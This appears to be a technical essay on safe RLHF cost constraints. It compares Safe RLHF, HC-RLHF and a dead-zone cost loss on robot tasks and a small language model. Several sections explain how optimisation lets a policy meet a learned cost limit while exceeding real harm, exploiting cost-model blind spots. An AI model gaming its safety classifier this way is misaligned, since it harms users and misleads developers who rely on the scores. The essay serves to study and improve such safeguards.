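$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; J_C(\theta)\big), \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] - d$$

$J_R$ is the average reward, $c$ is the classifier's probability that a response is unsafe, $d$ is the limit and $\lambda$ is fixed. While the average of $c$ is within the limit, the penalty is zero, so cost has no effect on training. Once the average exceeds the limit, the penalty applies at full weight. The paper acknowledges that this enforces safety only in expectation, but argues that a rule for every response would make training brittle.

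Using a probability as the cost restricts how much safe responses can compensate for unsafe ones. In the top row of the table, the average probability is 10 per cent, and making the safe responses safer could barely reduce it. If the classifier were calibrated on the policy's responses, the average would equal the expected share of unsafe responses, which is much closer to what a developer wants to control than the average of raw costs. But a weak limit could still allow many unsafe responses, and under any limit, the unsafe responses could all be on one topic.

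The paper backs its fixed penalty with a theorem. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in absolute value and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the best policy under the penalty exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ and earns at least as much reward as the best policy that obeys the limit. The idea is that the penalised optimum $\hat\pi$ must score at least as well on the penalised objective as the constrained optimum $\pi^*$, which pays no penalty. Therefore

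$$\lambda \times \text{violation} \;\le\; J_R(\hat\pi) - J_R(\pi^*) \;\le\; 2R_{\max}$$

Because rewards can run from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, the theorem guarantees a violation of at most $2\varepsilon$, not $\varepsilon$, unless rewards can't be negative. With rewards between −10 and 10, a multiplier of 200 would keep the violation within 0.1, not the stated 0.05. Doubling $\lambda$ fixes this. A bigger problem is that the experiments use a moderate fixed $\lambda$ without calculating $R_{\max}$, so the theorem does not directly cover the trained policies. The theorem also doesn't cover classifier mistakes. If the classifier gives dangerous answers a 0.01 probability of being unsafe, the policy can still be dangerous even though the theorem holds.

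High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), a 2025 method by Chittepu and colleagues, adds a statistical test. It first trains a policy against a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost limit, then checks whether an upper confidence bound on the policy's average cost is within the real limit. The method guarantees that the probability of an unsafe policy passing this test is no higher than a chosen value. "Unsafe" here means that the policy's average score from the cost model is above the real limit.

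Such a test protects against a lucky sample, but it still relies on the cost model's scores. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 responses from a policy whose costs are −6 for 90 per cent of responses and +4 for the rest. The sample average would be about −5, with a standard error of 0.09. The 95 per cent upper bound would be about −4.8, so the policy would easily pass at either of Safe RLHF's limits. The developer could instead have people label the 1,000 responses. If they labelled 100 as unsafe, the upper bound on the share of unsafe responses would be about 12 per cent, whatever the cost model's scores.

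### Control tasks with a known true cost

The clearest evidence that a policy can satisfy a learned limit while violating the real one comes from simulated robots, where researchers can count the actual harm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trained policies on three navigation tasks, in which a robot had to reach a target (Goal), push an object to a target (Push) or press the right button (Button). Each collision added 1 to the true cost of a 1,000-step episode, and the average cost per episode had to stay within 20, 35 or 40, depending on the task.

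Most of the training methods did not have access to the collision counts. They learned from comparisons showing which of two episodes had the lower true cost, and from labels marking whether an episode was within the limit. A program produced both from the true counts, so they contained no human error. The cost model scored each step and added up the scores, and a total of zero was supposed to correspond to the real limit.

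One baseline, PPO-BT, adapts Safe RLHF's way of learning costs. Li and colleagues do not give its loss, but the baseline almost certainly keeps the classification term, because they list Safe RLHF among the methods that use safety labels. They also give the baseline a learned limit of zero, and comparisons alone could not determine where zero falls. In another test, they ran their own method without its main change, which leaves the ordinary classification term in place. That version reached true costs of 28.05 on Goal and 42.50 on Push, so the problem does not come from leaving out the labels.

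The table gives averages over five runs. The policy in the third column trained on true costs, and the last column shows results for the researchers' own method.

| Task | Limit | Trained on true cost | Safe RLHF's style | Learned cost of the Safe RLHF-style policy | Dead-zone method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 0.12 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 1.62 | 34.86 |
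| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | −0.51 | 37.51 |

The Safe RLHF-style policies exceeded the real limits by 35, 20 and 27 per cent. On Goal and Button, their average learned cost was close to zero, so training had roughly met the learned limit. On Push it was 1.62, so some of the overshoot there may also have come from missing the learned limit. Policies trained on true costs ended within 5 per cent of each limit, so the optimisation algorithm was not the main problem.

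The usual accuracy figures were of little use for predicting which policies would exceed the limit. The Safe RLHF-style cost models were 85, 84 and 82 per cent accurate on the three tasks, and the dead-zone cost models were 87, 86 and 80 per cent accurate. On Button, the policy trained with the more accurate cost model exceeded the limit by nearly 11 collisions per episode.

The overshoot was smaller in three tasks where a simulated body has to run without breaking a speed limit. With a true-cost limit of 5, the Safe RLHF-style policies reached 5.58, 4.91 and 5.89, and the differences from 5 are well within the variation between runs. But when Li and colleagues set the limit at 20 for all six tasks, these policies exceeded it in every one, by 2 to 41 per cent.

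A learned limit can also be too strict. RLSF, another baseline, learns a yes-or-no cost for each step. Its policies had true costs of 8.20, 20.05 and 4.26 on the navigation tasks, far below the limits, but they earned much less reward. On Goal, for example, the return was 5.78, compared with 23.50 for the policy trained on true costs.

### The dead-zone loss

Li and colleagues attribute the overshoot to the distribution of the true costs. A robot that hits one obstacle is likely to hit others soon afterwards, so a few episodes have very high costs. Labels and comparisons record that such an episode was over the limit or worse than another, but not by how much.

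Suppose 80 per cent of a policy's episodes on Goal have 10 collisions and 20 per cent have 100. The average is 28, which is over the limit of 20. A cost model might score the safe episodes at −1 and the unsafe ones at 3.5. These scores classify and rank every episode correctly, yet their average is −0.1, which is below the learned limit of zero. This can happen because the classification term hardly raises an unsafe episode's score once it is well above zero, so the score does not have to grow in proportion to the number of collisions.

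A score can give the right probability that an episode is over the limit without measuring how far over it is. The average score may therefore be a poor estimate of average harm, even when the zero point is correct and $\sigma(C)$ is perfectly calibrated.

The researchers' remedy is to demand higher scores for unsafe episodes. Let $u$ be 1 for an unsafe episode and 0 for a safe one. The new classification term is

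$$L_{\text{dead zone}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-u)\log\sigma(-C) + u\log\sigma(C-\delta)\big]$$

With $\delta = 0$, this is the ordinary logistic loss. With $\delta = 1$, an unsafe episode has to score one point higher to reach the same loss. If the unsafe episodes in the example scored 4.5 instead of 3.5, the average learned cost would become +0.1, and training would begin to correct the policy.

The change works partly by moving the zero. Suppose a share $q$ of the episodes that look alike to the cost model are unsafe. Ignoring the ranking term, the loss is lowest where

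$$(1-q)\,\sigma(C) = q\,\sigma(\delta - C)$$

Setting $C$ to 0 gives the value of $q$ at the learned boundary, which is 50 per cent for $\delta = 0$, 41 per cent for $\delta = 1$ and 36 per cent for $\delta = 2$. So $\sigma(C)$ is no longer a calibrated probability. The method gives up calibration to make the average constraint stricter.

| $\delta$ | Goal: true cost (limit 20) | Goal: reward | Push: true cost (limit 35) | Push: reward |
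|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.05 | 24.55 | 42.50 | 4.15 |
| 0.1 | 27.46 | 24.79 | 40.26 | 3.81 |
| 1 | 18.50 | 23.41 | 34.86 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 16.49 | 22.51 | 30.91 | 2.96 |

In these results, a higher $\delta$ is stricter, giving lower true costs and usually lower rewards. Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that the dead zone recovers the heavy tail of the true costs. They prove that, after the same number of training steps, the dead zone gives every unsafe episode a higher score than the ordinary loss does. But the proof assumes that training can change each score independently, and it leaves out the ranking term. Its conclusion would also hold if the same constant were added to every unsafe score, which would not reproduce the shape of the true cost distribution.

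Their measurements support the claim on the navigation tasks. They used the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how much rearranging it takes to turn one distribution into another. On Goal, the distance between learned and true costs was 42.7 for the Safe RLHF-style model and 16.8 for the dead-zone model. In a driving task with a blocked road, however, the distances were nearly identical, at 6.0 and 5.9. The Safe RLHF-style policy still exceeded the cost limit of 0.1, while the dead-zone policy's true cost was 0.07, so something besides the overall shape of the distribution must explain the difference.

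The method also has a term that encourages the cost model to spread out its scores, to give the policy a clearer signal. Safe RLHF does nearly the opposite by penalizing large scores. Removing the term barely changed the final true cost on Goal (18.4), so it does not explain the safety gain there, but removing it lowered the reward from 23.4 to 20.7.

A simpler remedy would be to keep the ordinary loss and tighten the limit, as Dai and colleagues did when they moved it from 0 to −3. Li and colleagues tried this on Goal, training the Safe RLHF-style policy with limits of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. True costs fell, but the balance between reward and safety was worse than with the dead zone. They add that a developer with only labels would not know how far to tighten the limit. Choosing $\delta$ is similarly difficult. In a simulator, researchers can count collisions to see that 0.1 is too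 small and 2 is too strict, but nobody can do that for text.

### From simulated robots to text

Li and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta language model, on Safe RLHF's data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each policy's responses with those of the model before preference training.

| Training method | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, harmlessness | Average learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
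| Helpfulness reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | −2.97 |
| Dead-zone method | 80.7% | 82.1% | −3.03 |

The dead-zone policy won more often on harmlessness, even though its average cost was nearly the same as the Safe RLHF policy's. That is mildly encouraging, but win rates measure only which response is less harmful, not how many responses were unsafe or whether the zero point was better placed. The researchers call the experiment preliminary.

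The policy trained only for helpfulness had an average cost of −0.57, so it would already have met a limit of zero. Yet the policies trained with a cost model were much less harmful in Gemini's evaluation. With this model and cost scale, only a stricter limit could have made a difference by the end of training.

There are good reasons not to expect the same overshoot in text. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) argue in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* that learning reward and cost models first can work for language models, but that the errors in both accumulate in long control tasks, where one episode contains many actions. Safe RLHF's cost model scores a whole response once, so it has no step-by-step errors to add up. A language model that carries out a long series of actions would be closer to the robot.

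Reward and safety also conflict less in text. A robot that moves faster tends to collide more, whereas the policy trained only for helpfulness beat its starting model on harmlessness in 60.7 per cent of comparisons. When unsafe behaviour adds less reward, training is less likely to push a policy all the way to the limit. In text, the error may even make a policy too cautious. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports tests in which Safe RLHF's cost model flagged most safe responses as unsafe, which would have this effect if the limit were not adjusted.

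But human judgments are much noisier than the simulator's, and noise weakened the dead-zone method. On Goal, its distance from the true costs rose from 16.8 to 36.8 when 10 per cent of the preference labels were wrong, and to 82.8 at 30 per cent, slightly worse than the Safe RLHF-style model's 79.6. In BeaverTails, raters agreed on 60.91 per cent of harmlessness rankings. If every pair were equally difficult, a single rater would disagree with the majority about 27 per cent of the time, close to the level at which the method lost its advantage.

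The robot experiments are therefore weak evidence of how large the error would be for a language model. They do show that a policy can satisfy a learned constraint and still cause clearly more harm than the real constraint allows, even when the cost model correctly classifies more than 80 per cent of cases as safe or unsafe. The same failure could occur with text, because Safe RLHF's labels don't record severity and its constraint averages the scores.

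### How training finds the cost model's mistakes

Optimisation can make a cost model less reliable without changing any of its scores. Suppose a policy initially produces 500 safe and 500 unsafe responses per thousand. The cost model flags 95 per cent of the unsafe ones and 5 per cent of the safe ones, so 475 safe and 25 unsafe responses pass. If training removes every flagged response and keeps the others in the same proportions, 5 per cent of the remaining responses are unsafe, and the cost model flags none of them.

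But the missed responses may also be more helpful, since a full answer to a dangerous request often scores better on helpfulness than a refusal. If training makes them three times as likely relative to the safe responses, the policy produces 75 unsafe responses for every 475 safe ones, so nearly 14 per cent of its responses are unsafe. The cost model now catches none of these unsafe responses, although it would still catch 95 per cent of those in the original mixture. It is also miscalibrated on the new responses, because it gives them all a low probability of being unsafe.

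New labels on the policy's own responses can expose such mistakes. Safe RLHF collects these labels between rounds, but within a round the cost model stays fixed while the policy changes. Labeling responses from the end of a round and comparing those labels with the scores from the cost model used in that round would measure the drift. Dai and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Li and colleagues tested the value of fresh labels more directly. Their method uses 18,000 of its 20,000 queries before policy training starts and the other 2,000 on episodes from the policy as it learns. Without these fresh labels, the dead zone did not keep the true cost under the limit in either task, with costs of 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push. With the fresh labels, the cost fell to 18.50 and 34.86. The fresh labels might have helped more if the starting data had been less suitable, because the early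 episodes came from an agent that trained on true costs and may already have resembled those of a good policy.

The fresh labels also adjust $\delta$. If raters label 30 per cent of recent episodes unsafe but the cost model scores only 20 per cent above zero, it is missing some risks and $\delta$ should rise. The paper proposes adjusting $\delta$ by gradient descent on the squared difference between the two shares. It does not explain how to compute the gradient, which is difficult because the share above zero changes in jumps and responds to $\delta$ only after the cost model has been retrained. Comparing the shares is still useful, and a developer could use a few hundred labels to do it for a language model.

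New labels don't correct every error. The Safe RLHF-style baseline had the same budget of 20,000 queries and, according to Li and colleagues, was fully online, meaning it learned from new episodes throughout policy training. It still exceeded all three navigation limits. New labels can correct a cost model that puts the policy's latest behaviour on the wrong side of zero, but if the loss doesn't account for severity, more labels of the same kind won't teach the model to measure it.

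A policy may also produce many responses near the boundary, where a cost model is least certain. This should depend on the rule. An average limit tends to move the average cost towards the limit whenever exceeding it would bring more reward. The robot results fit this, since the learned costs were close to zero on Goal and Button. But the average can be at the limit while individual responses are far from it on both sides. For a given multiplier, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with $R - \lambda C$. That factor changes smoothly as the cost passes through zero, so it does not make responses collect there.

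With a strict cutoff for each response, by contrast, if the more helpful answers to a question about lock picking also have higher costs, the best answer that passes will be just below the cutoff. With a cutoff at zero, it might have a cost of −0.2, and a calibrated model would give it a 45 per cent chance of the label "unsafe". Small errors in the zero point would then change whether many responses pass. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report how many individual outputs fall within a point of the boundary, so this remains a prediction for language models. Labelling extra responses with costs between −1 and 1 at several stages of policy training would test it and show whether the zero point had moved.
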